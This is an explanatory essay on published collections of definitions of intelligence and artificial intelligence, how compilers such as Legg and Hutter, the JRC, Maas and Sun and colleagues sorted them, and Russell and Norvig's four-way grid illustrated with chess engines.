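# Collections of Definitions of Artificial Intelligence and How They Are Classified

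## What is being defined, and what kinds of definition there are

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to both a research field and the programs and machines it produces. The term dates from August 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, last updated in 2022, lists their proposal first.

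Researchers have never agreed on a definition of artificial intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) prints some seventy definitions of intelligence alone, and *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) cites a 2018 survey that found hundreds. A collection here is a published set of definitions taken from earlier sources. Some compilers also sort the definitions by asking a single question of each, such as "What does it compare the machine with?" That question is their principle of classification.

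### Four objects of definition

The phrase "definition of AI" covers four different objects, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Some definitions describe intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter write that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", where an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. This wording doesn't mention computers, and it applies to rats and people as much as to programs.

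AI can also be defined as a field of research, apparently without a settled definition of intelligence. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), written for lay readers as a series of questions and answers, defines the field as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". Because this definition contains the word "intelligent", McCarthy separately defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The next question is whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to human intelligence, and McCarthy answers "Not yet".

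Most laws and standards instead define an AI system. The most influential wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) trace how it spread in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. In the OECD's 2024 version, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, which can influence physical or virtual environments. The AI model is the component of the system that does the inferring. For present-day neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture. The system also includes an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. In a chatbot, for example, the stored instructions that shape its replies are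 part of the system but not the model.

The last thing being defined is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that is general in scope, usually by comparison with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. Other definitions use different thresholds.

None of these definitions can replace another. If a statute used Legg and Hutter's definition to specify which products it governs, it would define an ability rather than a product, and a firm's employees would have that ability as well as its software. The OECD definition, in turn, cannot be used to measure intelligence. A spam filter that has learned from labelled mail meets it, because the filter takes in messages, infers, and produces a decision that affects an inbox, but this doesn't establish how intelligent the filter is. The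 definition is also limited to "machine-based" systems, so it cannot be used to compare a person with a program. If a regulator adopted the standard of a well-educated adult from Hendrycks and colleagues, the law would exempt every narrow program, however harmful. Definitions of the field are different again, because a theorem about learning or a failed experiment can be good AI research without being an AI system.

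Collections sometimes mix definitions of different things. Most of the definitions on Rapaport's list concern the field. Nils Nilsson (1971) gives its goal as building machines for tasks that normally require human intelligence, and Margaret Boden (1977) describes it as the use of programs to cast light on intelligence in general and human thought in particular. But the last entry, from Wang, defines intelligence. In Legg and Hutter's collection, an entry from Peter Voss begins by defining intelligence as the ability to learn anything and ends with what AGI requires. Treating such entries as competing definitions of the same thing exaggerates how much they disagree.

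### Kinds of definition

Definitions also differ in purpose. A descriptive definition records how people use a word. Wang calls this a dictionary definition and notes that it can be reached through surveys and statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) points out that a poor fit with existing usage counts as an objection to a descriptive definition. A working definition states how a researcher or project will use the word. A poor fit with other people's usage does not refute it, though it may make it unhelpful.

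Wang gives a descriptive definition of AI as "nothing but what the AI researchers have been doing". A journal editor can use this definition to decide whether a submission falls within the journal's scope, since scope is a matter of precedent. The definition is circular, but this does no harm here because the editor already knows who the AI researchers are. If they have been publishing on theorem proving, heuristic search, expert systems, neural networks and data mining, then a paper on any of these topics is a candidate, and the editor need not ask what the topics have in common.

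The same definition is nearly useless for a research project. The techniques on that list rest on different theoretical foundations and suit different problems, and a team cannot pursue them all. It has to decide, for instance, whether its program should copy the way people solve a problem or merely solve it, and past AI work includes both. Wang warns of projects in which some design decisions follow one interpretation of "AI" and some follow another. If the interpretations are incompatible, technical fixes will not help. A descriptive definition also covers what has already been done, whereas a project needs a statement of what it is trying to build. Wang's own working definition of intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He thinks every AI researcher has a working definition, and that even those who consider the discussion a waste of time reveal theirs through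 the goals and evaluation standards they choose.

An operational definition gives a procedure for deciding whether, or how far, a term applies. An extreme case is the psychologist Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as "what is measured by intelligence tests", which Legg and Hutter reprint. Sun and colleagues offer Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, now better known as the Turing test, as an operational definition of machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge cannot tell which is which. McCarthy observes that a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but an intelligent machine might fail because it knows too little about people to imitate one. The test is therefore not a full definition, since failing it does not show that a machine lacks intelligence. Wang adds that Turing conceded this and offered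 the game only as a sufficient condition.

Legal definitions determine who has which duties. Sun and colleagues draw their criteria for a good legal definition from legal scholarship and drafting manuals. An official without technical training should be able to decide from the text alone whether a product falls under the definition. Each element should correspond to something an inspector can observe or document. The wording should describe functions rather than particular methods, so that the definition still applies when technology changes. It should also cover all the systems that legislators mean to govern and no others, even where this departs from ordinary usage. The last criterion most distinguishes legal definitions from scientific ones, because a legislature may have good reason to exclude something that every researcher would call AI.

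### Explication and Carnap's four requirements

Most serious proposed definitions of intelligence fall somewhere between recording how the word is used and stipulating what it should mean. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this approach explication, which means replacing a concept, for some purpose, with a more exact one. He described it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

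In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) follows Carnap's text closely and identifies two steps in explication. Whoever explicates a concept first clarifies which everyday concept is at issue, using examples of what does and does not fall under it. This clarification cannot be exact, because the everyday concept is not exact. The second step is to lay down explicit rules for the new concept. Carnap's stock example is fish. The everyday concept once included whales, and it serves fishmongers well enough. Zoologists replaced it with a concept Carnap calls *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes whales. They did so because the new concept worked better in biology, not because fishmongers had misused the word. Brun concludes that an explication often contains a definition but is not itself one, since the old and new concepts are distinct.

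Carnap held that a concept meant to replace an inexact one should be close to common use, exact, fruitful and simple. It can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. Wang applies them to definitions of intelligence.

Under the similarity requirement, a definition of intelligence must at least count an average human being as intelligent, or it defines something else. It must not depend so heavily on human biology or history that it rules out non-human intelligence, or be so broad that it includes a program for sorting numbers. It can ignore advertisers' use of "intelligent" to mean "better".

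An exact definition cannot use "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" without defining those terms first. If intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should also give some guidance on how to determine the degree. Mathematics can help, but only to a point. For example, the axioms of probability completely fix the mathematical meaning of "probability", but people still dispute what the word applies to in the world.

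Wang adapts Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness slightly. For Carnap, a fruitful concept figures in many laws or generalisations. Wang, writing with engineers in mind, asks that the definition set a clear goal and help a team decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce.

Carnap and Wang differ more on simplicity. Carnap considers it last, to choose between candidates that already do well on the other three requirements. Wang treats the final choice as a compromise, a kind of weighted sum of all four, and admits that researchers set the weights subjectively. Two people can therefore accept the same requirements, apply them honestly and still choose different definitions.

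How much weight each of Carnap's four requirements gets depends partly on the definition's purpose. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, starts from Carnap's method to find a definition that allows a fair comparison of humans with machines. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies the four requirements to AGI to settle public claims that it has arrived, and adds a requirement that Carnap never made, that whoever writes the definition should have no stake in the verdict. Aguilera Briones concedes that a forecaster, or an official who wanted early warning of danger, would weigh the requirements differently.

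The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to the whole method, writing that to replace a concept with a tidier one is not to solve a philosophical problem but "to change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap replied that many such problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing of value is lost when they disappear. Strawson's objection has little force against definitions of "AI system", a term about which few people had prior convictions, but more against definitions of intelligence. Someone who wants to know whether a machine really thinks may not accept a score for achieving goals as an answer. Carnap's reply will satisfy that person only if the original question was confused, which is the point in dispute.

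### What makes a classification sound

The labels "descriptive", "working", "operational" and "legal" are convenient, but they make a poor classification. "Descriptive" and "working" concern how a definition relates to existing usage, "operational" concerns its form, and "legal" concerns how officials use it. A sentence in a statute can therefore be both legal and operational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes its own list of kinds of definition as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

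In *Logical division*, Frické sets out the rules logicians have long taught for sorting things well. Each act of sorting should follow one principle, and the groups should cover everything there is to sort without overlapping. Frické's example of a failure is the London Education Classification, which divided people in education into teenagers, adults, older persons, parents and housewives. It mixes three principles, namely age, family relationship and occupation, so a woman of forty who has children and keeps house belongs in three groups. The scheme, as Frické gives it, also has no place for a child of eight.

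Stock remarks in *Deductive Logic* (1888) that overlap of this sort is the best warning sign that a classification mixes principles. Its absence proves little, though. Stock divides triangles into scalene, isosceles and equiangular. If "isosceles" means exactly two equal sides, no triangle falls into two groups, even though two of the names refer to sides and one to angles. The groups stay separate because equal sides and equal angles always occur together in triangles, but there is no such guarantee for the features used to classify definitions of AI.

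Legg and Hutter's collection has a mild form of the same weakness as the education scheme. It divides definitions into three groups: collective definitions, those of psychologists and those of AI researchers. The first heading refers to how many people back a definition, and the other two refer to profession. An encyclopedia article by a psychologist could therefore go in either of two groups, and Legg and Hutter need a special rule to place it with the psychologists. Herbert Simon, whom they list with the AI researchers, was also a professor of psychology. An individual philosopher's definition would fit none of the groups. This matters little in a paper meant to display definitions, but it would be unwise to compare the sizes of the groups or draw conclusions from how the definitions are divided.

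Aguilera Briones, by contrast, sorts definitions of AGI by "a single question applied uniformly", namely what each one counts as the unit of achievement. Several definitions combine two units. Aguilera Briones places each of these by its main unit and flags it as a hybrid. Without this rule, the groups would overlap. Aguilera Briones does not present the partition as the only possible one. That seems right, since a classification can follow the rules of division and still be uninformative. Sorting definitions of AI by the first letter of the author's surname, for example, would put every definition in exactly one group but would not show why the authors disagree. A useful principle has to pick out a difference that matters to the people who wrote the definitions or to those who must apply them.

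For any collection, it is useful to ask how the compiler sorted the definitions and whether the sorting shows authors disagreeing about one thing or writing about several. A harder question is whether a single operational definition could serve them all. Legg and Hutter were hopeful because they found that many definitions, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing in different words. Wang surveyed the main perspectives on AI and concluded that they are different research fields that share a name for historical reasons.

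## The main collections and how each was made

Hawley (2019) remarks in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* that there are so many possible short definitions of AI that people have published catalogues of them. The earliest relevant collections are older than the term "artificial intelligence" and come from psychologists who were trying to say what their tests measured. Computer scientists, European civil servants and AI policy researchers made the later ones.

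### Collections about intelligence

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* ran a symposium called "Intelligence and Its Measurement", which contained the views of fourteen leading investigators, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Edward Thorndike, whose essay comes first, defined intellect as "the power of good responses", where a response is good if it does justice to the facts. He called definitions pragmatic and spent most of the essay on a problem of measurement. He wrote that the child who is best of a thousand at mental multiplication will not be the best at verbal puzzles. A test score is therefore useful only to the extent that it predicts performance on other intellectual tasks.

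Lewis Terman, who came next, equated intelligence with abstract thinking and warned against defining it solely as the ability to pass a particular test. Two years later, Edwin Boring came very close to doing so in the definition quoted earlier. Terman also reported the objection that William Stern's definition, "general adaptability to the new problems and conditions of life", does not indicate the value of different kinds of adaptation. The same objection applies to many definitions in later collections, where adaptation is a common term.

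Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 exercise in 1986 with twenty-four experts. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) report in *Human Abilities* that the ability to learn and the ability to adapt to the environment were prominent both times. The new theme in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. According to EBSCO's summary of the 1921 essays, however, most contributors equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities, such as abstract thinking, and only some stressed learning or adapting. These two accounts of the same fourteen essays identify different common features, which is a reason for caution about the features that later compilers report.

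Legg and Hutter gathered a larger collection of informal definitions of intelligence over several years and wanted to show that one general definition could cover any kind of system. They described no search procedure; they included the definitions they came across, kept an updated version online and asked readers to send in more.

The published version has 71 entries. Legg and Hutter call 18 of them collective. Twelve of these come from dictionaries and similar word lists, four from encyclopedias, and two from groups of experts. One of the expert statements is from the American Psychological Association and the other has 52 signatories. Another 35 entries come from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own definition.

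Many of the entries are very short. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", Marvin Minsky defines it as "the ability to solve hard problems", and the AI researcher Roger Schank writes that it "means getting better over time". These definitions differ. A chess program of fixed strength meets Minsky's but not Schank's, because it solves hard problems but never gets better. Some entries contradict each other. Anne Anastasi writes that intelligence is "not a single, unitary ability", while Arthur Jensen calls it "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". Cyril Burt wants to exclude the effects of a child's zeal and industry, but George Stoddard's definition requires people to keep going under conditions that demand "a concentration of energy".

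Legg and Hutter nevertheless found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, is related to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. Together, these features give the definition of intelligence quoted earlier. Legg and Hutter leave out learning and understanding because they think both are implied, since an agent without them would not succeed in many environments.

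Legg and Hutter identified these features by reading through the list, but the words for them are spread unevenly across its groups. "Goal" occurs in nine of the 18 entries from AI researchers, in two of the 35 from psychologists and in none of the collective ones. "Learn" or "learning" occurs in twelve of the 18 collective entries. So goals, which Legg and Hutter state outright, are mainly a theme of AI researchers, while learning, which they leave implicit, is the feature dictionaries mention most. They could reply that anyone who solves a problem or adapts has a goal. That may be right, but it is an interpretation of the entries, and someone who doubts that the definitions agree need not accept it.

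*Intelligence across humans and machines* (2023), a later compilation, reaches the opposite conclusion from Legg and Hutter under the heading "There is no consensus for intelligence". It has one table of theories from computing and another of theories from psychology. Both label each theory by its scope (general, open-domain or limited to a specific domain), its modelling approach and how its author measures intelligence. Some theories get more than one scope label. The two compilations reach different conclusions partly because they compare theories on different points. Two theorists who both think that intelligence is adaptation will get different labels in the tables if one uses psychometric tests and the other observes behaviour, but Legg and Hutter would count them as agreeing.

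### Collections about artificial intelligence

Rapaport's list is the least formal of the collections. Its copyright dates run from 2001 to 2022, so it was started before Legg and Hutter's and updated after it. Rapaport put eighteen numbered entries in rough order of date, from 1955 to 2019, but did not sort them further or draw out common features. Three entries are messages from internet newsgroups, one of which includes the joke that AI is "making computers act like those in movies". Six others only direct the reader to discussions elsewhere.

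The jokes and messages are useful because several of them define AI by what is still unsolved or new in computing. According to a 1971 entry, Bertram Raphael suggested that AI is a collective name for problems that people don't yet know how to solve properly by computer. Rapaport notes that a problem therefore stops being AI once someone solves it. In a 1985 message, Wm Leler narrows the definition to problems that have no known efficient solution but that some intelligence can solve, such as recognising animals' faces in images. The software engineer Dick Keene, a self-described cynic, wrote in 1994 that AI is any algorithm that is new in computer science, and that once people accept it, "it's just a boring algorithm". He recalled that menus and scrollbars had once passed for AI.

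Hawley describes a similar "folklore" definition, in which AI is a computer doing what people used to think only humans could do. He considers it the definition most applicable to discussions of AI's effect on society. Under all these definitions, what counts as AI changes as programs improve, and Leler's own example no longer fits his definition. A compiler who admitted only books and official documents would probably have missed Leler and Keene, but messages like theirs are good evidence of how people use the word, which a descriptive definition has to reflect.

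The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, runs AI Watch, a project that monitors AI research, industry and policy in Europe. To do this, its staff had to decide what counted as AI, so *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020) analysed 55 documents published between 1955 and 2019. It grouped them by origin into 29 policy and institutional documents, 23 research publications and three market reports. Twelve of the 29 come from European Union bodies and member states, nine from other countries and eight from international organisations and standards projects.

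Samoili and colleagues complain that most of the definitions are vague and describe an ideal target rather than something a researcher could measure. They identify four characteristics that the definitions commonly mention:

- perception of the environment, including the complexity of the real world
- information processing, meaning the collection and interpretation of inputs
- decision making, which includes reasoning, learning and taking action
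- the achievement of pre-defined goals

Legg and Hutter's features also include environments and goals, but the two lists treat narrow programs differently. A program that perceives, processes, decides and reaches one fixed goal has all four of the Joint Research Centre's characteristics, but Legg and Hutter would rate its intelligence as low because it cannot adapt to other goals. The difference is sensible, since a monitoring project must include narrow programs in its count, while a theory of intelligence is meant to rank them.

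Once they had the four characteristics, Samoili and colleagues chose the definition by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI as the starting point for their own operational definition, a taxonomy and a list of keywords. The expert group's definition describes systems that, given a complex goal, perceive their environment through data, interpret the data, reason about it and decide on the best action. Samoili and colleagues prefer it because it covers everything that other definitions cover only in part, though they admit it is too technical for some uses, such as surveys of businesses.

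The four characteristics match the expert group's definition almost one for one, and Samoili and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing it. But the definition was itself one of the 55 documents, and it may have shaped what they looked for in the others. The match is therefore weak evidence that the literature as a whole supports the expert group's wording.

The 55 documents also define different things. Schuett (2019) noticed this in his own shorter list in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, where some definitions begin with phrases like "the science of" and others refer to a "software system". The range is wider in the Joint Research Centre's group of research documents, which includes three entries by Howard Gardner, a psychologist known for a theory of human intelligences, alongside four by John McCarthy, whose 2007 text defines a field.

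A second edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2021), extended the collection to 2021 and added the legal definition from the Commission's proposed AI Act. It also briefly describes other classifications, which sort AI itself rather than definitions of it, for example by families of algorithms or by the cognitive abilities that programs reproduce.

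### Collections made for governance

By 2023 policymakers were using many newer terms, such as "foundation model" and "frontier AI", often interchangeably. Maas (2023) mapped these terms in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. At least 37 of the terms have only one definition each, so the total mainly reflects how many terms people have invented and is a poor measure of how much they disagree about any one term.

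Maas took terms from academic papers, technical reports and public forums, and deliberately kept contested and outdated ones. He mostly left out terms for desirable kinds of AI, such as "friendly AI" and "trustworthy AI", partly because only some of them were meant to describe especially advanced systems.

Maas classifies terms by the aspect of advanced AI they pick out. Essence-based terms, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", describe the form of the system. Development-based terms name a supposed route to advanced AI. Other terms refer to AI's effects on society, regardless of the system's cognitive abilities, and risk-based terms refer to particular capabilities that could have extreme effects. Maas adapted this scheme from Schuett's four types of legal definition.

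Maas also distinguishes three purposes for defining AI: to build it, to study its effects and to regulate it. He does not sort the definitions by purpose, and the purposes match his four groups only loosely. He thinks definitions of form and route best serve people building AI, while definitions of effects and risks best serve people studying its effects on society. He thinks regulators could use almost any of the definitions, though those of effects and capabilities usually suit them better. The groups can also overlap. Maas puts "foundation model" with the terms for form, but Sun and colleagues quote a definition of these models as "pretrained on massive amounts of data", which is at least partly about how developers make them.

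Sun and colleagues asked more narrowly how existing texts define AI models and AI systems. The EU's AI Act gives different duties to the providers of each. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They excluded papers on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Removing duplicates left 896 papers, and they kept 37 after screening. They searched by hand for definitions from governments, standards bodies and other institutions, in documents up to October 2025, and copied more than 80 word for word.

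They compare the definitions along three dimensions. One is the parent category, the kind of thing a model or system is defined as. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls AI models "mathematical representations", while other definitions describe a model as the result of building or training. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an AI system as "an engineered system", while UNESCO describes AI systems as "information-processing technologies".

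Another dimension is which features a definition mentions. These may concern production (how developers build the thing), function (what it does) or, for systems, mechanism (how the system performs its function). If a system recommends films, recommending is its function, and inferring the recommendations from a viewer's history is its mechanism.

The remaining dimension is the relationship between model and system. Some definitions treat the model as the core of the system, where the main reasoning happens, while others treat it as a tool the system uses to produce predictions.

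A definition can be placed on every dimension, and it can mention both production and function. Sun and colleagues therefore avoid the fault of the education scheme described earlier, which mixed several principles in one set of groups, but they can't simply count the definitions of each type. They can show how definitions changed over time. A definition from 2016 describes machine learning models as "non-deterministic statistical approximations" with a limited scope, while by 2023 definitions of general-purpose models stressed competence across many tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that the meanings changed with the technology and that nobody had deliberately refined them.

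| Collection | What the entries define | Size | How the compilers group them | Recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium, 1921 | Human intelligence | 14 contributors | By contributor | Specific abilities; learning and adapting |
| Symposium, 1986 | Human intelligence | 24 contributors | By contributor | Learning, adapting, metacognition |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Intelligence | 71 entries | Collective, psychologists, AI researchers | An agent in an environment; success at goals; adaptability |
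| Rapaport, to 2022 | Mostly AI as a field | 18 entries, 6 of them pointers | Not grouped; rough order of date | None given |
| Samoili and colleagues, 2020 | AI, and in places intelligence | 55 documents | Policy, research, market | Perception, information processing, decision making, goals |
| Maas, 2023 | Terms for advanced AI | 101 definitions of 69 terms | Form, route, effect on society, critical capability | Themes within each group |
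| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | AI models and AI systems | Over 80 institutional definitions and 37 papers | Parent category, features, relation of model to system | Mostly shared descent from a few sources |

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The sizes in the table are hard to compare because the compilers count different things. Legg and Hutter count entries, some of which hold several definitions. James Drever's contains two numbered definitions, and Hans Eysenck's distinguishes three senses of "intelligence". The Joint Research Centre's 55 documents include four separate entries for McCarthy, three for Gardner and three for the OECD, while three publications by David Poole and co-authors share one entry. Giving McCarthy, Gardner and the OECD one entry each would reduce the total to 48, while splitting every entry that bears several dates would raise it to 62.

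Even Sun and colleagues, who are the most careful about method, refer to over 80 documents in their abstract but over 80 definitions in their findings. They report 83 instances for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model", and note that some instances are counted twice. The gap is wide enough to support their claim that definitions of systems are more common, but the double counting makes the exact ratio unreliable.

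Repetition is a more serious problem, since a reader may take ten similar definitions for ten independent judgements. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the statement with 52 signatories lists the abilities to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly", comprehend complex ideas and learn. The 2006 Wikipedia entry lists the same abilities in almost the same words and order. Legg and Hutter knew that dictionaries borrow from one another and tried to cite the original source, but they could not catch every case. For example, Sternberg and Kaufman trace the distinction between Eysenck's three senses to Donald Hebb in 1949, but the collection does not include Hebb.

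Collections also overlap with each other. Of the Joint Research Centre's 23 research entries, 16 have an author whom Legg and Hutter had already included, so when goals and environments appear in both collections, they come partly from the same people. Sun and colleagues show that most official definitions descend from the OECD's. Repeated wording is evidence that people have adopted a definition, which matters to a lawyer or a lexicographer, but it does not show that they reached it independently.

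The compilers' choices also affect the result. Legg and Hutter include Terman's definition from the 1921 symposium but not Thorndike's, although Thorndike's essay comes first. They took nine of the psychologists' entries, including Terman's, from one later source, whose editor had already made part of the selection. Sun and colleagues describe their database search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, but it excludes everything before 2012 and can easily miss papers that define a term in passing without calling it a definition.

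Text mining is one way to rely less on a compiler's judgement. *Defining definition* (2021) reports an automatic analysis of the wording of AI definitions. The most common opening category, "branch of computer science", had a probability of only 15 per cent, and "machine" appeared in about 12 per cent of the definitions. The paper concludes that there was no convergence on a dominant definition. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, saw strong similarities. Neither result settles how much the people who wrote the definitions agreed. A program that counts phrases may understate agreement by treating "branch of computer science" and "field of computing" as different answers, while a sympathetic human reader may overstate it by treating "adapt" and "achieve goals" as the same one.

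All the dictionaries that Legg and Hutter quote are English-language, although their psychologists include Alfred Binet and Jean Piaget, who wrote in French. Sternberg and Kaufman describe conceptions of intelligence that such a selection is likely to miss. In Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships. Chewa adults in Zambia count cooperativeness and obedience as important to intelligence, and the Confucian tradition stresses benevolence and doing what is right. None of Legg and Hutter's 71 entries mentions cooperation or obedience, and Burt's explicitly excludes moral qualities.

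Legg and Hutter could answer that a cautious and cooperative person is achieving goals in a social environment. This works for caution, which helps with almost any goal, but less well for obedience and benevolence, which partly concern what goals a person has. Legg and Hutter's definition leaves the choice of goals open. Adding more languages would not fully correct the bias either. Sternberg and Kaufman cite a study in San Jose, California, in which Latino parents tended to stress social competence, while Anglo and Asian parents put more weight on cognitive skills.

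Collections of policy documents often have explicit selection rules. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft and colleagues (2019) started with 83 documents. They kept only those in English with "artificial intelligence" in the title and removed a duplicate, which left 39. This rule excludes documents that discuss the same technology under another name. Sun and colleagues included Chinese texts, translated by a native Mandarin speaker with expertise in policy terms, but concentrated on China, the United States and the European Union. The Joint Research Centre's 2020 collection includes documents from Japan, China and India, but none from an African or Latin American government.

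## Human or rational, thinking or acting: the four-way grid

Most of the compilers described so far grouped definitions by who wrote them, or did not group them at all. The best-known classification by content comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. The book opens by sorting eight definitions into a four-cell grid. Researchers have since used the grid to code academic papers, survey answers and policy documents, and the US Congress put several of its phrases into a statute.

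### Two questions and eight definitions

Russell and Norvig classify definitions by whether they concern thought and reasoning or behaviour, and by whether they measure success against human performance or an ideal. They call this ideal rationality, which means choosing correctly given the information available. In a footnote to the third edition's opening chapter, *Introduction*, they explain that this contrast does not imply that people are irrational in the sense of unstable, only that they are imperfect, since not all chess players, for example, are grandmasters.

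The answers combine into four cells. The table shows one definition from each, as Russell and Norvig quote it.

| | Human standard | Rational standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Haugeland (1985): "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense" | Charniak and McDermott (1985): "the study of mental faculties through the use of computational models" |
| Acting | Kurzweil (1990): "machines that perform functions that require intelligence when performed by people" | Nilsson (1998): AI "is concerned with intelligent behavior in artifacts" |

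The second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* takes its definitions from eight textbooks. Krafft and colleagues' *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, which applies the grid, dates these books from 1978 to 1993. Those dates can only fit the first edition, because the second and third cite two books from 1998. Both are in the acting rationally cell, so Russell and Norvig must have replaced the definitions in that cell after 1995. One of the new definitions, by Poole and co-authors, defines "Computational Intelligence" rather than AI.

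All eight definitions describe AI as a field. The grid sorts them by the kind of machine researchers are trying to build, which is why people have also used the grid to sort definitions of AI systems.

Each cell has its own research tradition. The Turing test is the model for acting humanly. To pass it, a program would need to handle language, store knowledge, reason and learn. Russell and Norvig observe, however, that researchers have made little effort to pass the test. They compare this with flight, which succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

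Thinking humanly requires a theory of how people think, which researchers can get from introspection, psychological experiments or brain imaging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took this approach with their General Problem Solver of 1961. They wanted the program to reason like people as well as solve problems correctly, so they compared its reasoning steps with those of people working on the same problem.

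The "thinking rationally" approach goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, patterns of argument that always lead from true premises to true conclusions. By 1965, programs could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. Russell and Norvig see two obstacles to this approach. Informal and uncertain knowledge is hard to put into logical form, and a problem with only a few hundred facts can exhaust a computer's resources if it has no guidance on which steps to try.

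A machine acts rationally if it achieves the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when it cannot be certain. Sound reasoning is one way to do this, but a reflex can sometimes work better, as when a person recoils from a hot stove without deliberating first.

Of the four approaches, Russell and Norvig prefer acting rationally, and they built their book around the rational agent. They think this approach is more general than one based on logic alone. They also consider it better suited to scientific work than imitating people, because mathematicians can define rationality exactly and engineers can derive designs from the definition. Human behaviour, by contrast, is adapted to one particular environment.

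The current, fourth edition keeps both questions and all four approaches but drops the eight quotations. Russell and Norvig now present the grid as a map of what researchers have pursued rather than a way of sorting textbook definitions. In earlier editions they wrote that Turing designed his test "to provide a satisfactory operational definition of intelligence", but they now describe it as a thought experiment that avoids the vague question of whether machines can think. The biggest change concerns rationality. Russell and Norvig call building agents that do the right thing the "standard model" of AI, and argue that it is probably the wrong model in the long run because it assumes that people can give a machine a complete and correct objective.

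### A chess engine in each cell

Chess is a convenient test because programmers have built engines to more than one of these standards. In 1997 Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Stockfish as generally considered the strongest engine available today. Both engines belong under acting rationally because they choose moves to win, whether or not a person would play the same moves.

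Maia belongs under acting humanly. Its developers trained it on games between people to predict the move a person would make. Its successor, Maia-2, uses the players' ratings as well as the position, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's objective as matching human play at a given level, including mistakes. If players rated below 1100 usually overlook a threat, Maia-2 should overlook it too when set to that level. Stockfish would see the threat, so it would play better than Maia-2 but imitate those players less accurately.

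Maia imitates human chess players well but incompletely. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that it matches over 50 per cent of human moves, although a player has more than 30 legal moves on average. Maia shares the human preference for captures and checks, but the paper compared it with Leela, a strong engine, and did not find the human reluctance to move pieces backwards. *Matilda* (2026) reports that a later version, Maia-3, is now the most accurate predictor of human moves.

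A chess engine can match people's moves without matching their thinking. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the cognitive processes behind a player's decision. Maia also predicts moves without searching through possible continuations, whereas people often try out a move and the likely reply in their heads. To show that an engine thinks humanly, its developers would need a comparison like Newell and Simon's, in which they could ask players to think aloud and check whether the engine considers the same moves in the same order.

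The "thinking rationally" category would fit a program that takes the rules of chess and a position and proves that White can force checkmate in five moves, even if the program never plays a game. The rules are certain and easy to put into logical form, but the amount of computation is a problem. A program could in principle prove which opening move is best, but there are far too many possible games to work through.

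Researchers sometimes use human and rational standards together. To test how well language models play chess, *ChessArena* (2025) counts a move as a top move if Stockfish gives it one of the three highest chances of winning. It also includes a version of Maia as an opponent of roughly average human strength.

### Sweeney's count of research works

According to Krafft and colleagues, Sweeney used the grid in *That's AI?* (2003) to classify 996 works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Of these, 987 (99 per cent) concerned ideal behaviour or thought. Sweeney writes that people most commonly expect AI to mean machines that behave like humans, but only 27 works directly fitted that description.

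The two figures add up to 1,014, so at least 18 works belong to both groups. Only nine works were outside the ideal group, so at most nine of the 27 were about human-like machines alone. The groups can overlap because one piece of research can have both aims. Newell and Simon, for example, wanted their program to reach correct solutions the way people do. A model of human vision as statistical inference would also belong to both groups, since it describes people and follows ideal rules.

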